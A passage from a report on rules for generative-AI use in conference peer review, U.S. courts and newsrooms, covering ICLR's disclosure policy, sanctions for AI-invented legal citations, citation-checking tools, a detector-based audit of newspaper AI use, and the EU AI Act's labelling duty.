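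ICML's reviewers disagreed about what to do if nobody can enforce the limits. Some thought a complete ban would be the only defensible rule, because any permission would gradually expand. Others thought that unenforceable restrictions "punish honest reviewers while doing nothing about bad actors", and preferred to allow AI broadly and judge the quality of the reviews. Of the 723 people who answered a question about this, only 29 explicitly said that imperfect compliance would change the policy they preferred.

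ICLR is trying something in between for its 2027 reviewers. Its *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* lets reviewers use AI in limited ways but requires them to disclose it. Anyone who has AI generate or edit part of a review must also submit the assessment they originally wrote themselves and their exchanges with the model. Senior organizers can compare the two versions and may treat a substantial mismatch as misrepresentation and reject all of the reviewer's papers. These records give organizers something to check besides the reviewer's word, and could show whether the judgment came from the reviewer or the chatbot.

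The policy also makes disclosure more work, since only reviewers who admit to AI editing have to hand over a draft and a chat history. ICLR suggests that reviewers avoid this work by submitting their own unedited text. Some will probably do that, and others may use a chatbot without disclosing it. ICLR reserves the right to run detectors on the reviews, but some detectors usually miss light polishing.

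## Courts: certifying AI use and checking citations

Courts held lawyers responsible for their filings long before chatbots existed. In American federal courts, the main duty comes from Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which covers lawyers and people who represent themselves. As under the Illinois rule described earlier, anyone who signs a filing certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry and believe it is well founded in law and fact. It doesn't matter who or what wrote the draft. *Harboring No Hallucinations* (Rodriguez, 2026) quotes a 2024 California case in which the judge wrote that a lawyer's responsibility "is not diminished in the least when the machine goes rogue".

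Enforcement is less uniform than the duty. Judges usually raise invented citations themselves, by ordering the lawyer to explain why the court should not impose sanctions. In those cases, most federal appeals courts ask only whether the lawyer acted reasonably. A few require conduct close to contempt of court, and the Second Circuit, which covers New York, requires bad faith. When a motion for Michael Cohen, Donald Trump's former lawyer, cited three cases that did not exist, the judge thought Cohen's counsel had been extremely careless at most. He concluded that he could not sanction the counsel, who had honestly assumed that another lawyer had found the cases.

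### Proving that a case does not exist

Judges, like teachers, have difficulty confirming that AI wrote a text, but they can look up a cited case they suspect is imaginary. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes a free tool from the nonprofit Free Law Project that compares the citations in a brief with more than 18 million real ones. Some genuine decisions are missing from such databases, but a filer who read the case before citing it should be able to settle the matter by producing a copy, which is much easier than proving that you wrote your own essay.

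In 2023, in *Mata v. Avianca*, the case that made the problem famous, two lawyers suing an airline in Manhattan filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. *Guarding against artificial intelligence–hallucinated citations* (Glynn, 2025) reports that neither the airline's lawyers nor the court could find the decisions, so the court told the two lawyers to supply full copies. They produced only excerpts, which ChatGPT had also invented and which cited more nonexistent cases. Judge P. Kevin Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty. According to Vaquill AI (2026), a legal data company, he found bad faith because the lawyers had consciously avoided the truth and made misleading statements to the court.

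An invented case doesn't prove that anyone used AI. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) point to a made-up citation that a court discussed in 2009. People also mistype real citations. When the researchers ran an AI checker on appellate briefs from before ChatGPT, it found more than ten errors that the human authors had missed, including a volume number of 216 that should have been 276. Courts rarely need to know where an error came from. Vaquill AI counted 587 American decisions about lawyers' filings with apparently AI-invented material, and the records named a particular tool in only 117 of them.

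Liu and colleagues sort false citations into five kinds: cases that don't exist, real references attached to the wrong case name, wrong page numbers, altered quotations, and real cases that don't support the point. A database lookup can catch the first two, but checking for the others requires the text of the decision. They planted errors in excerpts from real briefs, added some AI-written case summaries, and had an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 search for the mistakes. The agent caught every nonexistent case and 97% of the mismatched names, according to their shorter account, *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* It did worst on page numbers, catching 18% of the errors by that account and 53% by the longer one, partly because free databases often lack official page numbers.

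The agent caught 84% of the errors, but its combined score for thoroughness and accuracy implies that about six in ten of its flags were wrong. A quarter of the citations in the test contained an error. Errors are presumably rarer in ordinary briefs, so an even larger share of the flags would be wrong there, just as a larger share of the students a detector accuses are innocent when few have cheated. A flagged citation is at least quick to check for someone who has the decision at hand.

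### What judges demanded after *Mata*

Judge Brantley Starr of the Northern District of Texas issued one of the earliest certification orders. It required filers to certify either that generative AI had drafted no part of the filing or that someone had checked any AI-drafted text against traditional legal databases. By the end of 2025, at least 300 judges had adopted orders or local rules on AI, according to National Law Review's *Preventing Fabricated AI Legal Authorities* (2025), but their requirements differed.

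| What filers must do | Example |
|---|---|
| State in every filing whether they used generative AI, and certify that someone checked it | Judge Nina Wang, federal court in Colorado |
| Name the tool and identify the portions that it helped to draft | Judge Stephen Vaden, U.S. Court of International Trade |
| Vouch for the citations, without mentioning AI | Florida state courts since June 2026 |
| Not use AI to draft memoranda | Judge Sharon Coleman, federal court in Illinois |
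| Nothing new, but remember Rule 11 | Judge Iain Johnston, federal court in Illinois |

The law firm Ballard Spahr (2024) describes the Vaden and Johnston orders. The judges in the last two rows sit in the same federal district, so a lawyer there may not know whether AI is allowed until the court assigns a judge. The federal district courts in Nebraska and Hawaii avoid this by applying one disclosure rule throughout the district. The Illinois Supreme Court's policy against requiring disclosure isn't binding on the state's courts, and several judges require it anyway, according to Ryan Walter's *Why AI Disclosure Rules Do Not Stop Hallucinated Citations, And What Could* (National Law Review, 2026).

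Orders that ask about any use of AI are hard to answer accurately because ordinary legal research software already uses it. UNC Law Library's *Judicial Guidance on the Use of GenAI in Court* (2026) points out that many orders confuse AI in general with generative AI, so a lawyer could violate one by running a routine Westlaw search without disclosing it.

Asking for the portions that AI drafted gives the judge more information, but lawyers rewrite one another's drafts, and after three rounds of editing nobody may be able to say which sentences came from the software. *Judicature*, a journal for judges, published the objection that disclosure orders can also expose a lawyer's private preparation for a case and discourage the use of tools that cut costs, in *Is Disclosure and Certification of the Use of Generative AI Really Necessary?*

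Under a ban, as described earlier, anyone who discloses AI use admits breaking the rule. Judge Coleman's ban covers drafting, so, as Walter notes, a lawyer could do the research with a chatbot, write the memorandum unaided and still file invented cases. Many lawyers might also not think of their legal research service as the kind of AI a judge had in mind. In a 2026 appeal, a lawyer admitted using CoCounsel, a Westlaw product, and the Sixth Circuit said the risk remains even when a trusted legal supplier provides the tool.

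In *Hessert v. Street Dog Coalition*, a litigant challenged Judge Wang's order as unconstitutional, arguing that it compelled him to speak, violated due process and equal protection, and intruded on work product (a party's private preparation). Judge Wang rejected these arguments as "without merit" in April 2026. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Constitutional Problem with Compelling AI Disclosures in Court Filings* (2026), a legal blog post, gives a fuller reason: courts already make lawyers state word counts, certify that they have served documents on the other side, and disclose who funded certain briefs. That seems right, but a trial judge's decision to uphold her own order doesn't bind other courts.

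### Florida and the Fifth Circuit drop the question about AI

In January 2026 Florida's two largest trial circuits began requiring certifications for filings prepared with generative AI. Esquire Solutions' *Florida Trial Courts Demand Disclosure of AI Use in Pleadings* gives the wording. In Miami-Dade, anyone who used generative AI had to say so on the face of the filing and certify that they had independently checked its facts, law and citations. Broward's certification also covered the accuracy of any AI-drafted language, including paraphrases and legal analysis. Violators risked fines and referral to the state bar for discipline.

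These rules lasted less than five months. In *In re: Representations by Signers of Filings* (2026), the Florida Supreme Court called the local orders reasonable but said they had created a patchwork. From June 15 it barred Florida's state courts from requiring filers to disclose AI use or to make separate certifications about accuracy. It instead amended the statewide signature rule so that everyone who signs a filing, including people without a lawyer, represents that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited". Courts can punish a false representation with anything from a reprimand to dismissal of the case.

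Florida signers vouch for the general merits of a document only to the best of their knowledge and belief, but the new clause about authorities has no such qualification. On its wording, a lawyer who sincerely believed an invented case was real has still made a false representation, so the defense that saved Cohen's counsel is unavailable. According to *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), Texas has proposed a similar rule requiring signers to represent that they had not fabricated citations, quotations or holdings. Federal judges in Florida can still issue their own AI orders. Under the Middle District of Florida's *Standing Order on AI*, from a judge in Jacksonville, repeat offenders risk having their claims dismissed.

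The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, had reached a similar view two years earlier. In November 2023 it proposed that lawyers certify either that they had used no generative AI or that a human had checked the output. Many lawyers commented that this added nothing, since they were already responsible for the accuracy of their filings, and in June 2024 the court announced it would not adopt the rule.

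Its 2026 decision in *Fletcher v. Experian* applied that position to a lawyer whose filing contained invented material. The court ordered her to pay $2,500. It did not need a special rule on AI to do so, and it did not decide which of the tools she named had produced the errors. It said it would probably have been more lenient if she had "accepted responsibility and been more forthcoming".

### Why the counts can't settle whether orders work

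Damien Charlotin, a researcher who teaches at HEC Paris, keeps the most widely used list of court decisions about AI-invented material. He had found 2,334 cases worldwide by November 23, 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). A separate British list reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

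Vaquill AI downloaded Charlotin's data in October, when it included 1,492 American cases. People representing themselves accounted for 885 of these and lawyers for 587. The lawyers' cases rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

This growth doesn't prove that existing rules have failed, because the number of AI-assisted filings has also grown. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) cites a sample of 1,600 federal complaints in which a detector flagged about 1% of the text as AI-generated in 2023 and about 18% in 2026. Suppose a court receives 100,000 filings a year. If 1% use AI and one in 20 of those contains an invented case, the court gets 50 bad filings. If 18% use AI and only one in 100 of those contains an invented case, it gets 180. The number of bad filings more than triples even though the error rate among AI-assisted filings falls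 by 80%. Critics still often cite the growth as proof that the rules have failed. Rodriguez concludes that Rule 11 doesn't deter enough, and Walter that "disclosure requirements of all kinds are not working".

The list also leaves out invented cases that nobody noticed, and Charlotin says it doesn't track all fake citations. It includes warnings as well as sanctions, so the total will rise if judges look harder or write about the problem more often. Courts that adopt orders may have the most trouble with fake citations or the most alert judges, and either would make the orders look useless or even harmful in a simple comparison with other courts.

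Charlotin's quarterly count fell from 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, and he logged 117 in the first eight weeks of the fourth. He mostly credits better AI models rather than the orders and sanctions. Some of the fall may also disappear as he finds more cases. His total grew by 812 between late May and late November, but he has logged only 493 cases for July onward. If the quarters go by the date of the decision, many of the additions were decisions he had missed earlier.

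Liu and colleagues are less confident that better models will solve the problem. They gave 92 legal drafting prompts to eight versions of ChatGPT that were free to use between 2023 and late 2025. About 25% of the case citations from the early versions were false. The rate fell to 1.2% for a mid-2024 version, then rose to 6.6% for GPT-5.1. Newer versions also cited more cases per document, and more obscure ones. But the experiment included no models from after late 2025, so it can't show whether Charlotin is right about 2026.

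No study seems to have compared courts that have AI orders with courts that don't. A fairly inexpensive way to do it would be to draw random briefs from both kinds of court, before and after each order took effect, and look up every citation. That would catch invented cases whether or not a judge had noticed them. It would miss some subtler errors, but researchers could estimate the share of filings with bad citations, which they can't do from Charlotin's list. Florida would be a good place to start, because some circuits had orders for a few months while others apparently did not.

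### What sanctions cost, and what candor saves

Sanctions vary widely. In the data that Vaquill AI downloaded, 158 of the American cases involving lawyers had a dollar figure above $1, and the median was $3,000. The largest was $110,204 in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, an Oregon case in which the lawyers deleted fake cases but left the legal claims that rested on them. The data include a flag for a professional sanction in 116 of the 587 cases.

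A typical fine may not outweigh the value of the time a lawyer saves by not checking. If verifying a brief takes four hours that the lawyer could bill at $300 each, skipping the work saves $1,200. A lawyer who cared only about a $3,000 fine would check only if an unverified brief had more than a 40% chance of leading to one. Most lawyers have more to lose than the fine, including clients and their reputation, since these rulings are public and journalists write about them. Still, Rodriguez has a point that judges should have more freedom to make offenders compensate the people they harm. Some awards of legal fees have been far larger than the penalties, including one of $85,568 in Florida.

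Courts also treat lawyers more leniently when they admit their mistakes. In June 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, fined lawyers in *Lnu v. Blanche* $2,500 each and suspended them from practicing before it for six months. It said a lighter penalty might have been enough if they had disclosed the AI use and apologized when they first asked to correct their filing. Law360's *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use* reports that in August a Florida appeals court fined a lawyer and referred him to the bar over at least 46 errors. In November a Delaware judge found that three lawyers had broken conduct rules but fined only two, $3,000 each. According to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, the third had received the brief at the last minute but still took responsibility for its errors.

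*After the Hallucination* (Feldman, 2026) reviewed 100 recent American cases involving lawyers and also found that serious consequences were much less common when lawyers promptly admitted the problem, and more common when they blamed others or gave misleading explanations. Candor may not explain the whole difference, since lawyers who confess quickly may also have made smaller mistakes, and nearly every serious error led to a serious consequence regardless. But judges have said in several rulings that honesty affected the penalty. In the earlier model, a confession lowers the sanction, F, though lawyers usually confess only after someone has found the fake case.

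### Links in place of disclosures

Critics of disclosure orders argue that they target the use of AI, which does no harm if the lawyer checks everything. Filing an invented case breaks Rule 11 whether or not the lawyer mentions the software. *Preventing Fabricated AI Legal Authorities* says certifications "change paperwork, not practice". A lawyer careless enough to skip the checking will probably sign the certification anyway.

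The article proposes a "Hyperlink Rule", under which every citation in an electronic filing would link to the authority on an official website or in a reputable legal database. Lawyers would discover a fake case when they tried to link to it, and judges could open the real ones with a click. New York's Commercial Division has let judges require such links since 2020. Walter would go further and have lawyers upload a copy of every case they cite, so that the filing system could automatically reject any citation without a matching document. Glynn has made a similar proposal for works cited in journal articles, where invented references are also a problem.

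Either rule would probably catch most wholly invented cases in lawyers' filings. But the hyperlink proposal exempts people without a lawyer unless the judge decides otherwise, and Walter discusses only attorneys. Self-represented people account for 59% of the American cases in the October data. Exempting them makes sense because many decisions are available only through paid services. Liu and colleagues suggest giving the public free access to court opinions and having courts screen citations when a document arrives. Screening would cover everyone, though courts would have to deal with the false alarms.

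Links would also do little to stop lawyers from misusing real cases. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) warns that checking only whether a case exists may not be enough. Hicks describes tests by Harvey, a legal AI company, in which even the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions that courts had set aside or conceded points their client didn't need to give up. A Ninth Circuit panel quoted in Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* said that a competent lawyer who uses AI "must also read and reason", and no filing system can confirm that a lawyer has done so.

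Defenders of certification reply that it teaches people about a risk they may not know. In Law360's *Judges And Law Scholars Divided Over AI Standing Orders*, Peter Kang, a federal magistrate judge in California, says that lawyers keep trying to avoid sanctions by arguing that they didn't know AI could invent cases. He sees his order as a way to educate both lawyers and people without lawyers. The law professor Raymond Brescia, whose work Rodriguez discusses, regards disclosure rules as a complement to sanctions because the rules apply before the harm happens.

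This argument is now weaker for lawyers, who have had more than three years of headlines about *Mata*, than for people without a lawyer, who file perhaps one case in their lives. Liu and colleagues say that courts' instructions for these filers don't mention AI or invented citations, and cite a New Jersey guide from late 2024 as an example. Someone who has to sign a sentence about checking citations will at least learn that they need checking. A statewide signature rule like Florida's is easier to overlook, although the Florida Supreme Court left local courts free to warn people in other ways.

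A certification can also make misconduct easier to prove, because a lawyer who signed a specific statement that they verified every citation can't easily claim an honest mistake about whether anyone did. That could matter most in the Second Circuit, where judges must find bad faith to impose Rule 11 sanctions on their own initiative. But a commentator for Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, worries that certifications make filings seem more careful than they are.

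### Opponents who miss an invented case

Opposing lawyers are better placed than anyone to catch fake citations, because exposing an invented case helps their own client. Students gain little by reporting a classmate, which is partly why the duty to report failed at Stanford and Princeton. Many lawyers still don't check their opponents' citations, and judges have begun to penalize them for it, as described in ABA Journal's *More courts are coming down on 'non-offending counsel' for AI missteps*.

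In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California appeals court fined the plaintiff's lawyer $10,000 for invented citations and quotations. It also found the appeal frivolous, but refused to make the lawyer pay the other side's legal fees, because the other side had apparently noticed the fabrications only after the court did. In *Nuvola v. Wright*, a Minneapolis judge called it "troubling" that a lawyer had not looked up his opponent's cases, though the judge did not sanction him.

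The result was harsher when Joan Pablo Torres Campos sued his former partner, Leslie Ann Munoz, for shared custody of their dog. Munoz's lawyer cited two fake cases in a letter. Torres's lawyer replied without noticing, then drafted a proposed order that cited the same cases, and the trial court adopted it. When Torres appealed, the higher court agreed that the judge had relied on fake cases but held that Torres had given up the right to complain, because his own lawyer had submitted the order.

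Thomas Wilkinson, who sits on the American Bar Association's ethics committee, told the ABA Journal that it is a "slippery slope" to sanction lawyers whose own submissions are accurate. His objection doesn't apply to the dog case, since Torres's lawyer put the fake cases into a document of her own. It is a stronger argument against penalizing lawyers who only failed to notice fake citations, though refusing to award fees is milder than a fine.

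Expecting opponents to check everything also adds to the cost of defending a case. *The New Pro Se* (2026) studied federal complaints that self-represented people wrote without using a court's standard form. Those that a detector flagged as AI-written had a median of 6.0 legal citations per 1,000 words, compared with 4.0 in complaints from before ChatGPT. Courts sometimes make the offender pay for the extra checking. In October 2026 a New York federal judge ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his false citations. According to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*, he had given them the "runaround" when they tried to collect the money themselves.

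## Journalism: newsroom rules, audits and labels

Newspapers have no equivalent of opposing lawyers with a reason to check every article, so errors and AI use are easier to miss than in court. Each newsroom mostly writes its own AI rules and decides what to tell readers. The best-known American code of ethics, from the Society of Professional Journalists, is getting its first revision in 12 years, partly because of AI. But the code is voluntary and nobody can enforce it (Noveck, *For a century, journalists have had a voluntary ethics code*, 2026).

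### What four newsrooms allow

The New York Times has especially strict rules for freelancers. In May 2026 it reminded all of them by email that they may not submit anything that generative AI has generated, modified or enhanced. The full policy, which Harrison Dupré quotes in *New York Times Issues Stern Warning to Its Freelance Writers*, also bans using AI to "clean up" or rephrase a writer's own prose. But the email, which Pugliese reproduces in *NYT just sent a memo to all freelancers on use of A.I*, allows high-level brainstorming as long as freelancers put no material for the story into the tool.

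Times staff have separate guidelines, which in 2025 let them use AI to write headlines, draft interview questions and suggest edits (Jackson, 2025, *The Gray Lady On the Cutting Edge*). The email to freelancers says that readers don't distinguish between them and staff. That is a good reason to hold both to the same standard, but it doesn't explain why freelancers face a stricter ban. A more likely explanation is that the Times can train its staff and choose their software, but mostly has to take a freelancer's word for how they worked.

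The Guardian's *Editorial Code of Practice Guidelines* (2026) covers staff, freelancers and other outside contributors. The newspaper requires its staff to take AI training and promises a footnote on any significant use of generative AI, according to *The Guardian updates its AI policies around training, trust and in-house tools*.

Japan's Asahi Shimbun adopted permission levels for AI on November 1, 2026. The newspaper sorts AI use into assisting, organizing and generating, and explains the use to readers when generation plays a large part, according to Media Innovation's *朝日新聞、取材・報道でのAI利用指針を策定 生成関与時は読者に説明* (2026). Its reporters may not publish images or video they have made with AI. Bloomberg's head of editorial standards described the company's AI principles in CJR's *How to Develop AI Guidelines* (2026).

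| Newsroom | What AI may do | What readers learn |
|---|---|---|
| New York Times (freelancers) | Help with high-level brainstorming | Nothing, since no AI text should appear |
| Guardian | Describe images, search archives, analyze documents, transcribe audio | A footnote on significant use |
| Bloomberg News | Analyze large data sets, speed up research, automate routine tasks | A label on significant use |
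| Asahi Shimbun | Assist, organize or generate, in separate classes | An explanation when generation plays a large part |

Newsrooms agree much more about who is responsible for errors. At Bloomberg, every journalist is responsible for every word they publish. The Associated Press lets its journalists use AI for translation, transcription, headlines and summaries, but requires a journalist to review all the output, according to MediaPost's *AP Revises Its AI Newsroom Guidelines* (2026). The British press regulator IPSO applies its accuracy rules to all published content, whatever tools produced it, as Steigenberger explains in *Does AI-generated content change editorial standards?*. arXiv and the Florida Supreme Court took a similar position.

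The disclosure rules are looser because they depend on words such as "significant". A reader who sees no footnote can't tell whether a reporter used no AI or used it in a way an editor considered minor. Some newsrooms have decided to tell readers nothing for now. Coda Story's *Our policies* asks journalists to note any material AI role in an internal record, and says a public policy will come when it can be "honest and specific rather than performative". Editors can consult the record if someone later questions an article.

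A written policy may also have little effect on how journalists behave. Tav Klitgaard, who runs the Danish outlet Zetland, told CJR he doubts that anyone ever looks at its policy. He said the newsroom relies on ingrained ethics and regular discussion. That could work well for people who share an office, but it is much less likely to reach a freelancer who sells one article a year.

### The audit of American newspapers

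Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) made the largest attempt to measure AI use in newspapers, in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*. They ran the AI detector Pangram on 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers published online between June and September 2025. It labeled 5.2% of the articles AI-generated and another 3.9% mixed, about 9% in total.

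AI use was much more common in smaller papers. Pangram flagged 9.3% of articles in papers with a print circulation below 100,000, compared with 1.7% in larger ones. A minority of the smaller papers accounted for much of the AI use. The mean rate per smaller paper was 8.5%, but the median was 2.9%. Among owners, Boone Newsmedia and CherryRoad Media had rates above 15%, while Hearst's was below 1%. Weather stories had the highest rate of any topic.

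Articles in languages other than English, mostly Spanish, had a rate of 31%, compared with 8% for those in English. Newspapers' use of software to translate articles that people had written is unlikely to explain most of this gap. When Russell and colleagues translated 300 English articles into 12 languages with GPT-4.1, Pangram became less likely to flag them, though they tried only one translation model.

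They also compared opinion pieces with news articles at The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal. In the summer of 2025, Pangram flagged 4.56% of the opinion pieces and 0.71% of the news articles, a ratio of 6.4. The ratio varied a lot between papers:

| Newspaper | Opinion pieces flagged | News articles flagged | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Post | 5.51% | 0.55% | 10 |
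| Wall Street Journal | 4.99% | 0.74% | 6.7 |
| New York Times | 2.94% | 1.80% | 1.6 |

Most writers of flagged opinion pieces were occasional contributors, such as politicians, executives and scientists. Regular columnists had a flag rate below 0.5%. Guests have less reason than columnists to care about a newspaper's conventions, and some probably have staff who write for them. Russell and colleagues recommend that newspapers ask outside contributors to state their AI use when they submit a piece.

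### What the disclosure figures count

To measure disclosure, Russell and colleagues read one flagged article from each of 200 newspapers. Only seven articles disclosed AI use, so 96.5% of authors disclosed nothing. The researchers also report that 94% of publishers did not disclose, but that figure is the share of the 200 newspapers that had no public policy allowing AI. Of those 188 newspapers, 186 had no public AI policy and two had published a ban.

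Most of the reporters had no public disclosure rule to break, so rule-breaking was much rarer in this sample than the 96.5% suggests, unless many of the papers had internal rules. Readers were no better informed as a result, but the remedy is mostly for the papers to adopt a rule rather than enforce one.

Taking one article from each paper also gives a small weekly with one flagged story as much weight as a site with hundreds. Some owners disclose routine AI use. Advance Publications does so for its weather reports, and Pangram flagged 81% of its weather stories. A random sample of all the flagged articles might have included more that disclosed AI use, though probably still not many.

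Russell and colleagues also followed ten reporters whose recent work Pangram had flagged at least three times. Across about 20,000 of their articles, the share flagged rose from nearly zero before ChatGPT to 40% in 2025. None of the ten told readers they used AI. The researchers emailed those with public addresses, and none replied. These reporters are among the heaviest users, so the 40% can't be applied to other reporters.

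In some of the articles, inaccuracy was a bigger problem than lack of disclosure. The researchers found at least one invented or unsupported claim in 41 of 100 articles that Pangram had labeled AI-generated, and in five of 100 that it had labeled human. Newspapers that publish AI drafts may also have fewer editors, so AI may not account for the whole difference.

### How far the audit depends on one detector

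Every estimate of AI use in the audit comes from Pangram, and two of the co-authors, Bradley Emi and Max Spero, work for the company that sells it. Still, false flags on purely human writing can't explain the main result. Pangram flagged five of 5,029 opinion pieces published before December 2022, or 0.1%. At that rate it would wrongly flag about 190 of the 186,507 news articles, but it flagged 17,059. It also classified nearly all of the ten reporters' older articles as human-written.

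The researchers checked Pangram against GPTZero on 1,000 articles. GPTZero gave the same label to 490 of the 500 articles that Pangram had labeled human, but to only 392 of the 500 that it had labeled AI-generated. If those rates held for the whole collection, GPTZero would flag about 6% of all articles if it flagged none of those that Pangram had labeled mixed, and about 10% if it flagged all of them. The 9% estimate therefore doesn't depend much on the choice of detector. But in the 6% case, nearly a third of GPTZero's flags would be on articles that Pangram had labeled human, so the verdict on an individual reporter depends a lot on which detector an editor uses.

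The results for opinion pieces are less certain. Pangram labeled 86.5% of the flagged ones mixed, its least reliable label, and the comparison with GPTZero did not include mixed articles. Since Pangram almost never flagged opinion pieces from before ChatGPT, most of the flagged authors probably used AI. It is much less clear how they used it, because the mixed label can cover both AI drafting and AI editing.

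Some flags may also reflect AI use by someone other than the reporter. Pangram classed a Calexico Chronicle article as human, but Russell and colleagues found a quotation in it that seemed AI-written, probably because the person quoted had sent in a prepared statement. A longer statement could have moved the whole article into the mixed category. The audit covers the summer of 2025, and both the software and newsroom rules have changed a good deal since.

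### Who found the errors

The best-known cases came to light through people who noticed something wrong.

In February 2026 Ars Technica published an article with quotations that an AI tool had invented. Scott Shambaugh, the programmer quoted, pointed out that he had never said them. The article appeared on a Friday, and the retraction is dated that Sunday. Ars Technica's *Editor's Note* (2026) says the quotations broke the site's written policy. According to Harrison Dupré, the article's writer lost his job.

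In early 2026 a reader told The New York Times that a freelancer's book review resembled one in The Guardian. The freelancer admitted that he had used an AI tool, which had worked material from the Guardian's review into his draft. The Times stopped working with him. He had broken its rules by using AI and by failing to disclose it, but the reader had noticed the plagiarism rather than the AI use.

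In August 2025 Press Gazette reported that Wired and Business Insider had removed articles by a freelancer who called herself Margaux Blanchard. An editor at another publication, Jacob Furedi of the magazine Dispatch, had become suspicious when she pitched him a story about a Colorado town he could find no trace of. Wired later explained that one of its editors had run her article through two AI detectors, and both had rated it as probably human. Wired's staff established that the story was false by checking its details.

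In a fourth case, people outside The New York Times publicly accused the author of a personal essay in its "Modern Love" column of using AI. Their suspicion was about the writing itself. She later told Harrison Dupré's publication, Futurism, that she had used chatbots to develop and edit the piece, and the public learned this only because she chose to disclose it.

These cases are a biased sample because they include only the articles that were caught. Outsiders can check for invented quotations and copied passages, but an accurate article drafted by AI leaves no such evidence, and the audit suggests that there are thousands of those. The cases do show that detectors have contributed little to exposing the worst errors, and that errors are exposed faster when someone is well placed to object. A man misquoted in a technology article complained almost immediately. The AI-generated quotation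 attributed to Pierre Poilievre, described earlier, stayed up for weeks, perhaps because it was a fair summary of what he thinks.

Editors could catch some of this before publication with traditional checks. CJR mentions a Wisconsin State Journal reporter who was fired after a story about a local development included a business, its owner and a quotation that AI had made up. An editor who tried to call the business would have discovered that all three were fake.

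### How readers understand labels

Readers say they want labels. In a Pew Research Center survey cited by Russell and colleagues, 76% of Americans said that knowing whether AI had made what they were reading mattered a great deal to them. But 56% said they would have less confidence in a news article if they knew AI had written it.

Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested AI labels in two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain, published in 2024 as *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*. Participants rated headlines, some of which were labeled "AI-generated". The label made people think a headline was less accurate and made them less willing to share it, whether the headline was true or false and whether a person or AI had written it. The effect was about a third as large as that of labeling a headline "false".

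In the second experiment, Altay and Gilardi varied what they told people the label meant. They concluded that readers who get no explanation assume AI wrote the whole thing without human supervision. That reading of "AI-generated" is reasonable but wrong for most uses that newsrooms allow.

Benjamin Toff and Felix Simon found that people trusted a news organization less when its articles carried an AI label, although they did not rate the articles as less accurate or fair. The loss of trust was concentrated among people who already trusted the news and knew more about journalism, presumably the readers a newspaper most wants to keep. It largely disappeared when the articles also listed their sources.

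That suggests newsrooms should explain more, as does the experience of Sahan Journal, a nonprofit newsroom in Minnesota. Its data reporter Cynthia Tu told CJR that readers reacted badly when the paper mentioned using AI without saying how, and well when it explained. But in the small news experiment described earlier, trust fell only when the disclosure was detailed. An explanation may help if it emphasizes what people did and hurt if it lists everything the software did, but no one has tested this well enough to be sure.

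Labels also seem to do little to protect readers from persuasion. Russell and colleagues cite research in which people found a political message about equally persuasive whether or not they knew AI had written it. A label on an AI-written opinion piece may therefore damage the author's reputation without making readers more resistant to the argument.

### The dilemma for an honest newsroom

Suppose a newspaper publishes 100 articles, of which AI drafted five and polished 30. If it labels all 35 "AI-generated", readers will think AI wrote the 30 that people wrote. If it labels only the five, readers will probably assume that the 30 involved no AI. Either way they are wrong about the same 30 articles, but only the first choice makes them trust the newspaper less.

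A competitor that labels nothing faces no penalty unless someone catches it. As with authors and students, the newspaper that discloses most can look as if it uses AI most. The editor of the Cleveland Plain Dealer described the newsroom's "AI rewrite specialist" in a column, and American Press Institute's *Being ‘Team Human’ when talking about AI* recounts the argument among journalists that followed. The audit flagged articles at other newspapers that had told readers nothing about using AI, and most of them faced no such argument.

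Different wording would solve part of the problem. A label such as "Maria Lopez reported and wrote this story, and software translated it from Spanish" leaves little room for the assumption that Altay and Gilardi identified. But writing such a label takes an editor's time, and a newspaper would need a reason to do it for every article that involved AI. Martin Schori, who used to run AI projects at the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet, told CJR that most readers don't much care which tools a newsroom uses. He thinks they want to know whether a journalist made the bigger decisions and who is responsible.

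### The European Union's labeling duty

The EU has written a similar distinction into law. Under Article 50 of its AI Act, anyone who uses AI professionally to generate or alter text must disclose this if the text is published to inform the public on matters of public interest.

The disclosure requirement has a large exception for text that has gone through human review or editorial control, as long as a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. If an editor reads and corrects an AI draft and the newspaper publishes it under its own name, the article needs no label, but a website that automatically posts a chatbot's news summaries must label them. The exception doesn't cover deepfakes (realistic AI-made images, audio or video), so a paper must disclose those even if an editor approved them.

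This mostly removes the dilemma for European newsrooms by letting them say nothing. It also fits how readers understand labels, because if only unreviewed text must carry one, people who take "AI-generated" to mean that no human was involved will usually be right. But a newspaper that voluntarily labels an article its editors did review will look as if they hadn't, so the law may discourage the fuller disclosure that many readers say they want.

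The Act also doesn't say how carefully a reviewer must read a text. A reporter had supposedly handled the Marie Claire article that still had a chatbot's comment in it. The European Commission has been working on a voluntary code of practice to help publishers comply. Its first draft, in December 2025, proposed that those relying on the exception keep a record of who reviewed the text and when. A regulator could then ask for the record, but an editor can sign off on an article without reading it as easily as a lawyer can sign a certification.

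Under the Act's timetable, the publishers' duty took effect on August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing other parts of the law and giving companies whose text and image generators were already on sale more time to add machine-readable marks to their output. It did not propose changing the publishers' duty. National authorities enforce the duty, and the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (for small companies, whichever is lower). The Act can also apply to publishers outside the EU if people use the AI's output in the EU, but it is unclear whether a few European readers of an Ohio newspaper's website would be enough.
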